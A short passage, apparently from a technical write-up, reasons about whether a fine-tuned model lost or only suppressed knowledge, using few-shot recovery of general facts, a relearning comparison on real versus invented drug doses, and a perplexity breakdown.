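The tuned model's 12-point shortfall on general facts disappears when the prompt includes examples, so the model had kept this knowledge but wasn't using it. With 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the difference from the base model extends about 3 points either way, which rules out a loss of 5 points or more. The tuned model has improved at mathematics.

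The model's recall of drug doses hardly improves with examples or retraining. The developer then trains one copy of the model on the missing doses and another on the same number of invented doses for made-up drugs. Both copies need about 400 steps. The model doesn't appear to relearn the real doses any faster than it learns invented ones, so it has probably lost them.

The 20% rise in perplexity is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong. Almost all of it comes from wording rather than the lost doses. If only the dose tokens had changed, perplexity would have risen from 8.0 to 8.06, and the rule would have classed the missing doses as suppressed.
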